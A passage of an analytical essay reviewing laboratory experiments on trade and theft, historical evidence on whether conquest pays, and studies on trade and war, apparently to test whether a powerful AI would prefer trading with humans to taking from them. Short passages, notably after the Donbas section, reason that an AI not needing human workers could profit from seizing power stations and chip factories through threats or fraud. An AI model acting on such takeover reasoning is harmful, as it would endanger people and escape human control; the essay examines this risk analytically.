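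Crockett and colleagues ran six sessions each with groups of two, four and eight. Sixteen of the 18 groups discovered exchange, 12 of them by the second period, but specialization took much longer.

| Group size | Students who specialized by the end | Share of the possible gains from trade achieved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | almost 50% |
| 4 | 77% | about 50% |
| 8 | 22% | just over 20% |

A pair that achieved half the possible gains would earn 113 cents per period, compared with 56 without trade and 170 with full specialization. The average for pairs is misleading because three pairs came close to full efficiency and three stayed near self-sufficiency, including two that never tried to exchange anything. One successful pair realized only in period 18 that they could give each other items, and both members specialized completely in the next period.

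Students in groups of eight had more potential partners but did worse. Nearly every possible pair exchanged something at least once, yet few formed a lasting partnership. Only four of the seven other students were the complementary type, and many students gave up looking. Telling students in groups of four exactly what they could produce made little difference.

Starting in smaller groups helped much more. In another six sessions, eight students spent 20 periods in pairs and ten in groups of four before all eight came together. Efficiency rose steadily toward the maximum in three sessions, rose sharply after the last merger in two, and never exceeded the self-sufficient level in one. Two-thirds of the students specialized and at least doubled what they could have earned alone, and each of them traded only with their original partner. This fits Becker and Murphy's view that a larger market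 helps little if coordination is too costly.

### Adding theft to the village

In *Exchange, Theft, and the Social Formation of Property*, Kimbrough, Smith and Wilson (2010) changed one rule so that students could drag items out of other people's houses and fields at no cost. Nobody enforced property rights. Each session again began with pairs that merged into a group of eight.

In some groups, members nevertheless came to respect one another's property. This happened when members organized themselves, understood the gains from trade, persuaded the others that theft hurt everyone, and then showed by their actions that they meant it. In further sessions, Kimbrough and colleagues offered students private ways to protect their goods, but on average these made the outcome worse.

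A patient thief might stop because stealing earns more at first but can end trade. A student who makes 130 reds and steals 44 blues, instead of trading for 30, earns 130 cents in that period rather than 90. If the victim then goes back to self-sufficiency and trade ends, the thief earns 30 cents per period. Under the same condition that applies to Thompson's taxing AI, trade is better if the discount factor is at least (130 − 90)/(130 − 30), or 0.4. Students in a session of little more than an hour would easily meet that condition until the last few periods.

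But the experimenters fixed those payoffs, and their village excluded the two possibilities that matter most in the case of a powerful AI. A student could take another's goods but could not take over the field that produced them, or use stolen goods to become better at stealing. If a thief could seize the field and keep it running, theft would bring in at least 130 cents in every period, and no amount of patience would make trade the better choice.

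The students' conversations show how some groups succeeded. *Further Towards a Theory of the Emergence of Property* (Wilson, 2015) examined the chat from four experiments with 480 participants in 60 sessions. The instructions described moving items in neutral terms, but the participants used "steal" and related words about fifty times as often as they appear in ordinary American English. Some groups agreed within a few messages to leave each other's goods alone. In one session, a thief kept taking goods while the others explained that everyone was losing real money and offered to help. The thief replied that it was just a game. Another group agreed to steal only from the worst offender and kept to the agreement.

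That thief had a point, since the stakes were low. In the original experiment, which had no theft, students earned an average of $12 to $14 in 90 minutes, plus $5 for showing up on time. The rules also banned threats, so nobody could demand a larger share in return for not stealing. In Fearon's model, by contrast, a party with more power gets a larger share even if it never attacks.

Wilson admits that the participants had grown up with secure property and brought the morality that goes with it into the laboratory. Experience inside the laboratory matters too. In *Historical Property Rights, Sociality, and the Emergence of Impersonal Exchange*, participants in three separate villages needed a good they could get only from abroad. Those who had played earlier periods without enforced property rights were worse at building the relationships that specialization and long-distance trade required,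 so theft may reduce trade even after it has stopped.

### Other rules about taking

People do not always settle on the rule that an economist would expect. *Learning to respect property by refashioning theft into trade* (Kimbrough, 2010) put all eight participants together from the start, which made it harder for them to agree to leave each other's goods alone. In five of six sessions, participants instead developed a convention of "mutual taking", in which they traded by letting others take some of their goods and taking some in return. Wilson quotes one participant's version, in which fields were open to everyone but houses were off limits.

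Wilson also describes an experiment modeled on whaling. Participants chased circles worth 60 cents or $1 across a screen. If n people claimed the same circle, each received 1/n² of its value. Two people who claimed a $1 circle got 25 cents each, and the other 50 cents were lost.

Ship crews in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries used two rules to avoid such disputes. For slow whales, a crew had a claim only while its line held the whale. For whales that fought and dived, a crew kept its claim as long as its marked harpoon was in the animal, even if the line had come loose. Cooperative groups in the laboratory readily adopted the first rule when the circles were slow and easy to catch. They did not reliably adopt the second when the circles were fast and hard to catch, although they could buy colored lines that marked who had struck first. Wilson's explanation is that people resent losing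 something they already hold more than failing to get something they expected.

People can sometimes strike bargains even when property is insecure. In *Bargaining in the Absence of Property Rights*, Bar-Gill and Engel (2016) tested whether parties need secure rights to reach efficient deals, and concluded that such rights had a limited effect on efficiency. However, striking a single bargain is easier than specializing for years in the expectation of further bargains.

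### Producers, predators and a government

Duffy and Kim (2003), in *Anarchy in the Laboratory (and the Role of the State)*, removed trade and conversation altogether. In each of 30 rounds, ten students at the University of Pittsburgh chose whether to be producers or predators, which the instructions called Type B and Type A. Producers divided their time between production and defense, and predators lived off what they took. The share of output that producers kept was:

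f = 1/(1 + θP/D)

P is the number of predators per producer, D is the time producers spend on defense divided by the time they spend producing, and θ measures how effective predators are. Duffy and Kim set θ at 3.4. Their theory then predicted seven predators and three producers, with the producers spending 70 percent of their time on defense. The group would produce $5.40 of output per round, with each predator getting 60 cents and each producer 41 cents.

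If everyone produced and nobody spent time on defense, each would earn $6. But nobody could rely on that, because under the model's formulas one predator among nine undefended producers would take all $54 they made.

In another set of sessions, an eleventh student acted as the government, earning the same as a producer, and set the share of time that every producer had to spend on defense. If the government required 80 percent, a lone predator would get about 93 cents, less than the $1.20 from producing, so nobody should steal. At 70 percent, a lone predator would get about $2.26, more than the $1.80 from producing.

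The students behaved much as the theory predicted. In the last ten rounds without a government, an average of slightly more than seven of the ten were predators, and producers spent 56 percent of their time on defense, less than they should have. In one session, everyone chose to be a predator in two rounds. With a government, defense averaged 79 percent and the number of predators averaged only 0.6. Each of the three students who acted as the government found that 80 percent defense worked, then tried lowering it to 70 percent in the hope that everyone would go on producing, but had little success.

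Average earnings were $28.60 per student without a government and $34.95 with one. Both were less than a fifth of the $180 each student could have earned over 30 rounds without theft or defense. Even in the sessions with almost no theft, most of the possible output went into preventing it.

These results are bleaker than those from the village, partly because the students in Duffy and Kim's experiment could not talk, identify a thief or lose a trading partner by stealing. The government's success also depended on it sharing the producers' interests. A government that could keep what it collected might behave more like Thompson's taxing AI.

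Duffy and Kim also report two earlier experiments on the theory of production and arms. In a 1998 experiment by Yvonne Durham, Jack Hirshleifer and Vernon Smith, pairs of participants divided their resources between producing and taking. They produced less when taking was more effective, and under some conditions the gap between partners' incomes was smaller than the gap between their starting resources, as Hirshleifer's paradox of power predicts. John Carter and Charles Anderton found in 2001 that participants turned more to predation when it became more effective relative to defense.

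In *Anarchy, Groups, and Conflict* (2012), participants could use a commodity to generate earnings, plunder others or protect themselves. Letting them form groups and pool their resources did not lead to more cooperation. Wilson, who helped run the experiment, says loyalty to a group encouraged wasteful spending on plunder and defense. If AIs joined forces to protect their property, they might likewise become better at taking other people's.

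### Software that learns to trade

*Heuristic Learning and the Discovery of Specialization and Exchange* describes simple software agents that adapt by following rules of thumb. With suitable settings, they matched the results of groups of eight people in the village. Like the people, they also did better when a large group grew out of smaller ones.

Kimbrough's agents were less successful at predicting what people would do about theft. They returned favors and adjusted their choices step by step toward whatever earned more. He set them up to match human behavior when property was secure and then made theft possible. People invented a convention of mutual taking, but the agents did not, so their behavior no longer matched. Once Kimbrough made that convention available to the agents, they adopted it and again behaved like people.

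More flexible agents can learn much about trade from experience. In *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Johanson and colleagues at DeepMind trained agents by trial and error to produce, exchange and consume goods in a simulated landscape. The agents' production and prices responded to changes in supply and demand in the directions economics predicts. Some agents became merchants, buying goods in regions where they were cheap and carrying them to regions where they were expensive. However, the researchers had given the agents ready-made actions for bartering, whereas the students in the village had to discover exchange for themselves.

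Agents built on language models start with much more knowledge. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Bansal, Hua and colleagues created a market in which some agents shopped for consumers and others sold for competing businesses. The best models came close to the ideal outcome when searching was easy. But as in the village, more potential partners did not automatically lead to better trades, and results worsened sharply as the market grew. The agents also tended to accept the first offer they received, which made a fast reply far more valuable than a good product.

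In *Artificial Leviathan* (2024), by Dai, Zhang and colleagues, language-model agents had to survive in a simulated world where they could farm, trade or rob one another. At first they fought without restraint. Later they submitted to a single ruler and then cooperated peacefully, much as the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes had argued people would.

The close match with Hobbes calls for caution, because language models learn from human writing, which includes Hobbes, Smith and many stories about thieves and kings. An agent that moves from robbery to peaceful trade may have worked out that it gains more by trading, or it may be repeating a familiar story. Changing the rewards for robbery and trade would help show which. An agent that still traded when robbery was safe and gained it far more would be following something other than its own gain. It would therefore not be the kind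 of AI that the case for trade is about, which pursues its goal by whatever means work best.

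## Whether conquering an industrial economy pays

Students in the virtual village could steal each other's goods but not the fields that produced them. Conquerors also take the fields, and usually the people who work them. The record of what conquerors gained is the closest thing in history to a test of whether trading yields more than taking.

### Angell's argument

The British writer Norman Angell argued in *The Great Illusion* (1910) that conquest could no longer enrich anyone. If a conqueror confiscated shares, ships or mines, the shock would spread through a banking system that his own country's businesses relied on and cost him more than the property was worth. If he left property with its owners, he would gain only the job of governing them. After Germany annexed Alsace-Lorraine from France in 1871, the province paid the German treasury about $5.6 million a year. But Prussia paid just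 as much per person, and Angell thought that holding the province cost Germany more than it brought in.

Angell also pointed to bond prices. Belgian government bonds paying 3 percent sold for 96 and German ones for 82, so investors accepted a 3.1 percent return from Belgium, a weak country, but wanted 3.7 percent from Germany, which had an army of two million. Angell inferred that financiers knew Germany would have to leave Belgian wealth untouched even if it conquered Belgium. But investors may instead have wanted a higher return from Germany because they worried about how much it was borrowing. Angell called war irrational, as the World Peace Foundation notes in *The Great Illusion 114 Years On*, though many readers think he declared it impossible.

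In *The Economics of War and Conquest*, Jones (1915) replied to Angell that a conqueror could gain, but that the expected gain was considerably less than the cost of the war.

Later writers reached Angell's conclusion for other reasons. Many argued that a conquered people will strike, sabotage machines and work slowly, so the conqueror spends his gains on policing them. Others argued that a modern country's wealth consists largely of knowledge and capital, which can leave the country or lose their value under occupation.

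### Liberman's test

In *Does Conquest Pay?*, Liberman (1996) examined five cases: the German occupation of Belgium and Luxembourg in 1914–18, the French and Belgian occupation of the Ruhr in 1923–24, the Japanese empire, Nazi-occupied Western Europe and the Soviet bloc. He asked only whether an occupied economy yielded more than it cost to control, leaving out the costs of winning the territory and of other countries' retaliation.

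One way to judge the yield is to compare it with what the conqueror gets from his own people. If a government puts 60 percent of its own country's output into a war and extracts 30 percent of an occupied country's, the occupied country contributes half as much as home territory with the same output would. According to Alex Danchev's critical review in Times Higher Education, *Vassals can be good for you* (1996), Liberman estimated overall that a surly vassal is worth about half as much as a committed ally.

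Liberman argued that industrial countries are worth more to a conqueror because they produce more beyond what their people need to survive. He also thought they were easier to control. Factory workers, unlike farmers, have to buy their food, so a conqueror who controls jobs and rations can make them choose between working and starving. Modern transport and communications help the conqueror's police as well as the resistance. But these methods work only for a conqueror ruthless enough to use them.

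Nazi-occupied Western Europe fits this account best. Scherner and White's *Paying for Hitler's War* reports that France and the Netherlands each delivered a third to a half of their industrial output to Germany. Belgian industry made about 65 billion francs' worth of goods for German buyers between May 1940 and September 1944. Gillingham's *The Baron de Launoit* (1974) notes that this was more than the Belgian state's entire budget over the same period. Foreign countries covered a quarter to a third of Germany's war costs. Angell was wrong to think a conqueror would have to leave Dutch and Belgian wealth alone.

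Ruthlessness does not fully explain how much a conqueror gains. Germany treated Poles, Ukrainians and Russians far more brutally than it treated the French, yet Liberman found that West Europeans contributed far more per person to the German war economy. Western economies were more productive, and their officials and managers mostly kept working. Denmark, which Germany ruled comparatively mildly, delivered only about a tenth of its industrial output. Germany seems to have gained most where it kept local institutions running but could credibly threaten the people who ran them.

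### Belgium and the Ruhr

Liberman conceded that conquest paid little in Belgium during the First World War and in the first phase of the Ruhr occupation. He blamed the occupiers' lack of ruthlessness in both cases.

On January 11, 1923, five French divisions and one Belgian division entered the Ruhr, the center of German heavy industry, according to TheCollector's *French & Belgian Occupation of the Ruhr*. They came for coal and coke because Germany had fallen behind on its war reparations. Miners and railway workers refused to cooperate, and the German government printed money to support them. In a book discussed in RealClearHistory's *Ruhr Occupation Sped Weimar Demise* (2019), the historian Conan Fischer stresses how willing the people of the Ruhr were to resist. The French were also unsure what they wanted. Varga's *Survey 1st Q. 1923* (1923) observed that they announced a different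 aim every week, such as securing coal deliveries or punishing Germany.

The passive resistance lasted until September, when the German government could no longer afford it. The early failure may also have happened because France had occupied only part of Germany, so a government outside the occupied zone could pay people not to work. In Belgium during the First World War, an American-led relief program fed much of the population, which must also have weakened the threat of hunger. People in both places could refuse to work without starving. A harsher occupier might have cut off this support, so this explanation is compatible with Liberman's, but it implies that a conqueror's success depends on more than his character.

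### How France paid for its own occupation

After 1940, the French had no such support. *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II* (Occhino, Oosterlinck and White, 2006) describes how Germany extracted so much without having to seize it piece by piece.

Germany charged France 400 million francs a day for the occupation, far more than the occupation cost. The collaborating Vichy government kept control of French economic policy. It had the Bank of France credit the money to a German account, and the Germans spent it on French goods. The government sold bonds to the French public to take the new money out of circulation before it could drive up prices. It also froze wages and rationed goods. Germany set the exchange rate at 20 francs to the mark, which overvalued the mark by 50 percent or more and made French goods cheap for Germans.

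A former French finance official recalled that the Germans always paid properly, but with money they had stolen from the French, so much of this would have looked like ordinary trade to an observer.

France's occupation payments to Germany came to 20 percent of French GDP in 1940, when the occupation lasted only half the year. They rose to 37 percent in 1941 and 1942 and 55 percent in 1943, then fell to 28 percent in 1944, as the Allies liberated the country. Altogether they exceeded a year's prewar output and were a heavier burden than other famous indemnities.

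| Indemnity | Share of one year's GDP |
|---|---|
| France, 1815–19 | 18–21% |
| France, 1871 | 25% |
| Germany, 1923–31 (Germany defaulted) | 83% |
| France, 1940–44 | 111% |

The yearly figures are somewhat too high because official GDP leaves out the black market. If the black market added 20 percent to output, the share for 1943 would be about 46 percent. But the payments do not include loot. Germany seized about 154 billion francs' worth, roughly a third of a year's prewar output, and took most of it in 1940.

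The historian Alan Milward estimated that Germany's revenue from all the occupied countries equaled 40 percent of what it raised by taxing its own people. France supplied 42 percent of that, so France alone added about 17 percent to German tax revenue. Controlling France was cheap because French officials collected the taxes, sold the bonds and eventually drafted workers for German factories.

Exploitation also reduced the output Germany could take from France. Real wages fell by about 40 percent between 1939 and 1944, and people worked less. Occhino and colleagues attribute the drop in work partly to patriotism and partly to low pay, so a conqueror can lose output even if nobody joins the resistance. By the fall of 1943, 1.4 million French prisoners of war and civilian workers were also in Germany, about a tenth of the French labor force. Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, saw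 that French factories could not produce more while they were losing workers, and he won exemptions from the labor draft for some plants. The draft also drove many people into the resistance.

Occhino and colleagues estimate that the wartime policies cost the French the equivalent of a fifth of their consumption for twenty years. In their model, raising wartime tax rates on both wages and capital above about 57 percent would have reduced revenue, because people would have worked and invested less. Even a ruthless conqueror faces such a limit, as does Olson's ruler who taxes instead of plundering. According to the Wilson Quarterly (2008), they later concluded that a victor probably could not extract more than this without dismantling the defeated state.

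But the German occupation of France lasted only four years. A conqueror can use up stocks of goods and let machines wear out for that long, so his gains will look larger than he could sustain. Nobody knows how much France could have paid in a tenth or twentieth year.

### Longer occupations

Japan ruled Taiwan from 1895 and Korea from 1910, and it seized Manchuria in 1931. It found little industry there to plunder, so it built railways, mines and factories and drew food and raw materials from its colonies. Liberman counts this empire among the conquests that paid. But a conqueror who uses this strategy has to invest for years before he profits, and he must also keep what he builds. Japan lost its whole empire in 1945, after its expansion into Southeast Asia led to war with the United States.

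The case that the Soviet Union profited from its bloc is weaker. It took substantial resources out of East Germany right after the Second World War. Liberman argued that it also needed little force to control Eastern Europe, intervening militarily on a large scale only three times. He acknowledged that it later paid its allies large subsidies, but he counted their military spending, which exceeded the subsidies, as a benefit to Moscow.

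Brooks (1999), in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*, finds this unconvincing. He cites a RAND Corporation estimate that the Soviet empire cost as much as 3 percent of Soviet national product in 1980. Eastern Europe accounted for 64 percent of that, or about 1.9 percent of national product. In 1988, the Soviet premier was shocked by a report that put the subsidies to Eastern Europe at $17 billion a year. Brooks doubts that the East European armies were worth so much, since most were weak and several might not have been loyal. He also suggests that East Europeans stayed quiet partly because of the subsidies and the Soviet troops stationed nearby, which would make both part of the cost of control.

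### Countries that were never conquered

Brooks also objects to how Liberman chose his cases. Liberman included a country only if an invader had defeated it and controlled it well enough to try to extract something. This excludes the countries that fought hardest, such as Britain in the Second World War or Vietnam between 1946 and 1975. The qualities that kept Germany out of Britain would probably have made Britain expensive to occupy. Liberman's results may therefore show only that conquest pays in countries where people resist less than usual.

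Advanced economies have also changed since 1945. Stephen Van Evera argued that they depend on a free flow of information, which an occupier has to cut off to prevent revolt. Liberman replied that cameras and databases help an occupier watch people, and he expected knowledge workers to give in to the threat of hunger like anyone else. Brooks accepts that these workers might not rebel, and that a fast-moving conqueror could close the borders before many skilled people escaped.

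Brooks's own arguments hold even if the conquered population obeys. A conqueror can ship machines home, but many are now worth little without the workers trained to run them. Investors will risk money on new products only if they believe that nobody will confiscate the profits. A conqueror can't credibly promise this, because the people he rules can neither vote him out nor hold him to any rule. He could invest his own country's capital instead, but that would leave less for use at home. Brooks also expects less innovation, because many companies have tried to encourage it by supervising workers less closely, and a conqueror who fears revolt has reason to supervise them more.

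Brooks adds that companies have spread production across many countries. When he wrote, Nike had its managers and researchers in Oregon and made all its products abroad, so an invader of Oregon would not have captured any Nike factories. Similarly, the conqueror of a country that makes bicycle frames but imports the gears would get few bicycles unless foreign suppliers kept selling it gears.

Brooks thinks these arguments together show a significant decline in the gains from conquest, though he considers no single one decisive. They are deductions that no invader has yet tested by occupying one of the most advanced economies.

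### The cost of the war

Liberman accepted that conquest usually does not pay once the costs of war and other countries' reactions are included. This is the main complaint in Danchev's review, which quotes Liberman's own examples. Germany's invasion of Belgium brought Britain into the First World War. Hitler's conquests added greatly to Germany's resources, but the coalition against him was stronger still. Soviet control of Eastern Europe led to NATO and an expensive arms race.

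This is close to what Jones wrote in 1915, and it limits what we can conclude from Liberman's evidence. A conqueror can gain from holding an industrial economy and still lose more in the war to take it. Whether it does depends on how hard the victim fights and whether anyone else is strong enough to intervene.

### Russian-occupied Ukraine

Russia's occupation of eastern Ukraine is the main current case. Little reliable information gets out, and many of the figures come from Ukraine, a party to the war. The Moscow Times' *Systemic Degradation* (2026) describes a former industrial center where industry has vanished and most available jobs are low-paid government work or tied to the occupation. Ukraine's National Resistance Center says Russia has moved factories' equipment to its own territory or handed the factories to Russian companies, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Only 30% of residents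 in temporarily occupied Donbas have jobs* (2025). RBC-Ukraine's *Occupied regions in crisis* (2025) cites Ukrainian military intelligence as saying that more than 3,000 businesses in the occupied Donbas have shut down completely.

Russia also pays heavily to keep the region going. The Moscow Times reports that the occupied regions will receive record federal subsidies in 2026, including 78 billion rubles, or about $1 billion, for Donetsk. The total is uncertain, because RBC-Ukraine's *Russia cuts funding for occupied Ukrainian regions, boosts propaganda spending* (2025) reports that, according to Ukraine's foreign intelligence service, Russia plans to cut spending there. But even Russian officials do not expect the regions to support themselves soon. According to the Ukrainian news outlet Most, a Russian deputy prime minister said in October 2025 that their budgets should reach a balance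 normal for Russian regions by 2036. The subsidies leave out the coal, grain and land that Russia takes, so they do not show its full gains and losses.

Russia has been ruthless in the Donbas, so the case counts against the idea that ruthlessness is enough to make conquest pay. France surrendered within six weeks in 1940, with most of its factories and workers still in place. The Donbas, by contrast, has been damaged by years of fighting, and many of its people have fled or gone to the front.

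Russia may still gain something from occupied Ukraine without the people who lived there before. Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Russia Rebuilding Occupied Ukraine for Extraction* reports that the occupation authorities are transferring land, property and mining rights to Russians, while the Kremlin offers doctors, teachers and officials housing and higher pay to move there. More than 60,000 Russians reportedly already live in Mariupol. Ukrainian intelligence, quoted in UNN's *Russia plans to start exploiting Donbas subsoil this year*, says Russia sees Donbas minerals as a way to cover budget shortfalls.

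Russia still needs people to work the mines, even if it brings them from elsewhere. Angell thought that a conqueror who destroyed a population would also destroy his own market, which he called "commercially suicidal", and Speer tried to keep French workers in French factories because Germany needed what they made. An AI that could run the mines and factories itself would not need people as workers or customers, so these reasons for restraint would weaken or disappear. Strikes would do it little harm, and it could do without the engineers and investors whose loss Brooks expects to hurt a human conqueror. But it would still lose whatever the fighting destroyed. Power stations and chip factories would take time and materials to replace, so the AI would have reason to avoid a destructive war, but not to avoid seizing these facilities through threats or fraud.

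## Whether trade makes war less likely

The sixth premise of the case for trade is that depending on partners is safe enough. One reason to believe it is that partners who trade heavily lose something valuable if they fight. The French philosopher Montesquieu wrote in 1748 that "the natural effect of trade is to bring about peace", because one nation has an interest in buying and the other in selling. Half a century later, Immanuel Kant made a "commercial spirit" one of three supports for perpetual peace, along with representative government and international law (Russett, Oneal and Davis, *The Third Leg of the Kantian Tripod for Peace*).

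The trade a country would lose by going to war is an opportunity cost of war. As in Fearon's model, this cost widens the range of settlements that both sides would prefer to fighting. Salib and Goldstein appeal to the same idea when they compare trade between people and AIs to trade between countries.

After the Second World War, European governments acted on the argument that trade makes war less likely. Ito (2025), in *Trade and War, Revisited*, recalls that the French foreign minister Robert Schuman proposed putting French and German coal and steel under a shared authority, which grew into the European Union. France and Germany have not fought since, but they also became stable democracies and joined the same military alliance, so their case cannot show how much trade contributed to the peace.

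The standard counterexample is 1914. World trade had been growing for decades, Britain and Germany were among each other's best customers, and Germany was Russia's largest trading partner. *Make Trade not War?* (Martin, Mayer and Thoenig, 2007) compares world trade with the frequency of conflict from 1870 to 2001 and finds no clear relationship. Trade and conflict both rose before 1914 and collapsed between the world wars, but after 1945 trade grew while conflict became less frequent.

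The First World War disproves the claim that trade makes war impossible, but it is compatible with the weaker claim that trade makes war less likely, since German leaders may have feared Russia's growing strength more than they feared losing customers. To test the weaker claim, researchers have to compare many pairs of countries over many years.

### Why the early studies disagreed

Most of these researchers use the Correlates of War project's records of disputes between states. The project defines a war as a conflict that kills at least 1,000 soldiers. Fewer than 100 conflicts between states since 1815 meet that definition. That is too few for reliable statistics, so researchers usually also count lesser disputes, such as blockades, border violations and troop movements. Each pair of countries in each year is one observation.

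Oneal and Russett (1999), in *The Kantian Peace*, examined the years 1885 to 1992 and found that economic interdependence significantly reduced the risk of a dispute, as did democracy and shared membership in international organizations. Barbieri (1996), in *Economic Interdependence*, examined 1870 to 1938 and found that interdependence could make conflict more likely. Her data had 14,341 observations, including 270 disputes and 14 wars.

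Part of the disagreement comes from how they measured dependence. Oneal and Russett divided a country's trade with its partner by the country's GDP, while Barbieri divided it by the country's total trade. Gartzke and Li (2003), in *Measure for Measure*, point out that a simple identity connects the two:

trade with partner / GDP = (trade with partner / total trade) × (total trade / GDP)

Suppose two countries each have a GDP of 1,000. The first has total trade of 100, half of it with its neighbor. The second has total trade of 800, a tenth of it with its neighbor. Barbieri measures dependence as a share of total trade, so the first country is five times as dependent on its neighbor, at 50 percent against 10. Oneal and Russett measure it as a share of GDP, so the second is more dependent, at 8 percent against 5.

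Gartzke and Li tested both measures on the same data. They found that disputes became more likely as trade with a partner rose as a share of total trade, and less likely as it rose relative to GDP. Countries with high trade shares tend to trade little overall, so Barbieri's measure may partly reflect isolation. The GDP measure comes closer to what a country would lose by fighting. The first country in the example would lose only 50, even though half its trade is with its neighbor.

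A study that ignores distance can also make trade look dangerous when proximity is the cause of the conflict. Neighbors trade more than distant countries do, and they have more borders, minorities and resources to quarrel over. Martin and colleagues report that between 1950 and 2000, the chance of a dispute in a given year was about 5 percent for pairs of countries less than 1,000 kilometers apart and 0.3 percent for the rest. They note that Barbieri did not control for distance.

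Russett and Oneal (1999), in *Assessing the Liberal Peace with Alternative Specifications*, repeated their critics' methods on data for 1950 to 1992. They found no relationship between trade and peace across all pairs of countries, but they did find one among neighbors and pairs that included a major power, which account for most disputes. The evidence grew stronger as they introduced their own preferred measures of dependence and distance. A result that depends this much on the choice of sample and measure calls for some caution. However, distant countries may have nothing to fight about no matter how little they trade, which could explain why the relationship doesn't appear across all pairs.

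The hardest problem is that conflict also reduces trade. Martin and colleagues estimate that a dispute between two countries initially cuts their trade by more than 35 percent, and that trade takes about 17 years to return to normal. Two countries may therefore trade little because they are enemies. The news article *For better trade, give peace a chance* (2010) reports that Omar Keshk, Brian Pollins and Rafael Reuveny examined the assumptions behind earlier studies and concluded that peace promotes trade, not the reverse. Hegre, Oneal and Russett (2010), in *Trade Does Promote Peace*, replied to two studies that had reached this conclusion. They argued that one had not properly accounted for countries' size or power and, after correcting for this, found that peace and trade promote each other.

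### Trade with a rival and trade with everyone else

Martin and colleagues, whose paper appeared in its final form in 2008, made the argument more precise by asking what happens when a country can also buy from others. In their model, a dispute arises for reasons that have nothing to do with trade, and the two sides negotiate. Each knows better than the other how well it would do in a war, and each exaggerates its prospects to win concessions. If war would be very costly, the two can still reach a deal despite the exaggeration. If war would cost little, their claims may leave no deal that satisfies both, and they fight. The chance that a dispute leads to war is:

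chance of war = 1 − (L/V)²

L is the share of its welfare that each side would lose in a war, and V measures how uncertain each is about the other's prospects. Trade enters through L:

L = σλ/(σ − 1) + τ·b − [λ/(σ − 1) − τ′]·m

Here b is the share of income a country spends on imports from its rival, and m is the share it spends on imports from everyone else. War destroys a share λ of both sides' capacity to produce and raises the cost of trading by τ with the rival and by τ′ with others. The number σ measures how easily buyers can replace one country's goods with another's.

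Suppose war destroys 10 percent of capacity and raises the cost of trading with the rival by 40 percent, but does not affect other trade. Let σ be 6 and V be 0.16. A country that spends 5 percent of its income on imports from the rival and 20 percent on imports from others would lose 13.6 percent of its welfare in a war, and the chance of war is 28 percent. If imports from the rival double to 10 percent of income, the chance falls to 5 percent. If imports from others rise from 20 to 50 percent instead, the chance rises to 34 percent, because the country relies less on the goods that war would make scarce.

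This second effect occurs only if war does little harm to trade with third countries. Martin and colleagues found that disputes had no significant effect on a country's exports to third countries and reduced its imports from them by about 5 percent at most.

They then tested the model on 219,947 observations from 1950 to 2000, including 1,150 disputes. To reduce the problem of conflict affecting trade, they used trade figures from four years earlier. They also controlled for distance, past disputes, democracy, alliances and how similarly the two countries voted at the United Nations. Trade between two countries reduced the risk of a dispute between them, while their trade with other countries raised it. Both effects were strongest for countries close together.

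To see how large the effects were, they calculated the risk of a dispute in 2000 and then recalculated it with trade at its 1970 level.

| | Less than 1,000 km apart | 1,000 to 2,000 km apart |
|---|---|---|
| Actual trade in 2000 | 3.31% | 1.32% |
| Trade between the two countries at its 1970 level | 4.63% | 1.71% |
| Trade with everyone else at its 1970 level | 1.93% | 1.01% |
| Both at their 1970 levels | 2.74% | 1.21% |

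Thirty years of globalization thus raised the risk for near neighbors by about 20 percent, from 2.74 to 3.31 percent. That is roughly the increase expected if the two countries had ten fewer years of peace behind them. For countries more than 2,000 kilometers apart, the risk was tiny with or without globalization.

In the model, if the whole world divides into two blocs, more trade between them can only deter war, because neither has outsiders to buy from. Martin and colleagues conclude that globalization makes local wars more likely and global wars less likely. In 1914, however, two coalitions went to war after decades of growing trade, so whatever deterrence trade provided was too weak to prevent it.

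### Later tests

The finding that trade with a rival reduces conflict has held up better than the finding that trade with others increases it. Lee and Pyun studied 243,225 observations from the same half-century, according to an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Free Trade and Peace* (2019). They too found that trade between two countries promotes peace, especially between neighbors. But they found that openness to the rest of the world does as well, particularly between countries far apart.

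Ito repeated Martin and colleagues' test on data for 1976 to 2014. Both effects appeared when he used trade from the same year, but when he used trade from four years earlier, as they had, neither was statistically significant. Martin and colleagues had also tried to isolate the effect of trade by using changes in trade that conflict should not have caused, such as those due to European tariff preferences for poor countries. Ito found errors in how they had coded the preferences, and after he corrected the errors, the method no longer gave usable results.

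Ito compares each pair of countries with itself over time. He estimates that doubling trade lowers the yearly risk of a dispute by 0.05 percentage points, which is a larger reduction than it seems because only about 0.44 percent of his observations involve a dispute. The effect is clear between democracies, much weaker between a democracy and an authoritarian state, and absent between two authoritarian states. His explanation is that voters can remove a government that ruins their trade, while an authoritarian ruler has less reason to care.

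*The “Peace Dividend” of International Trade*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, takes another approach to separating cause from effect. As air transport improved relative to shipping, trade grew more between some pairs of countries than others, for reasons unrelated to how well they got along. Using this difference from 1962 to 2014, the paper finds that more trade significantly reduced both the probability and intensity of conflict.

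### An experiment with Israeli voters

Nobody can assign trade to countries at random, but Jha and Shayo (2018), in *Valuing Peace*, did something similar with individuals. About six weeks before the 2015 Israeli election, they randomly divided 1,345 Jewish Israeli voters into a control group and a group that received financial assets tracking Israeli or Palestinian companies and funds. People who received the assets had an incentive to trade them actively for up to seven weeks, and the researchers gave them no political messages.

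The groups had begun with similar political views. The Monkey Cage's *If you want Israelis to favor peace negotiations, let them trade stocks* (2018) reports that by the end, people who had traded were about five percentage points less likely to vote for the hawkish Likud party and four to six points more likely to vote for parties that wanted to restart the peace process.

Peace talks tend to raise asset prices, so the traders might have voted to make money. Jha and Shayo found that this motive did not explain the change. Israeli and Palestinian assets had similar effects, so the effect does not seem to have required a stake in the other side's economy. More likely, people learned how much conflict costs by following the market.

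This experiment is unusually good evidence that economic exposure can change minds, because participants received the assets at random. It is weaker evidence about war, because they held financial assets for a few weeks and did not depend on the other side for goods. A shift in votes also affects whether a country fights only indirectly, through elections and the government's decisions.

### Cutting dependence on a rival

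If trade with a rival restrains both sides, a country that reduces its dependence may become less safe. Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig (2025), in *The Fragmentation Paradox*, apply this idea to the United States and China. They keep the earlier model of negotiation but add what each side concedes to keep the peace:

chance of peace = [(C₁ + C₂)/η]²

concession by country 1 = (C₁ − C₂)/2

C₁ and C₂ are what war would cost the two countries, as percentages of consumption, and η measures how uncertain each country is about the other's true costs. The chance of peace depends on the sum of the costs, and the concession depends on their difference. A concession might be territory, access to resources or a loss of prestige.

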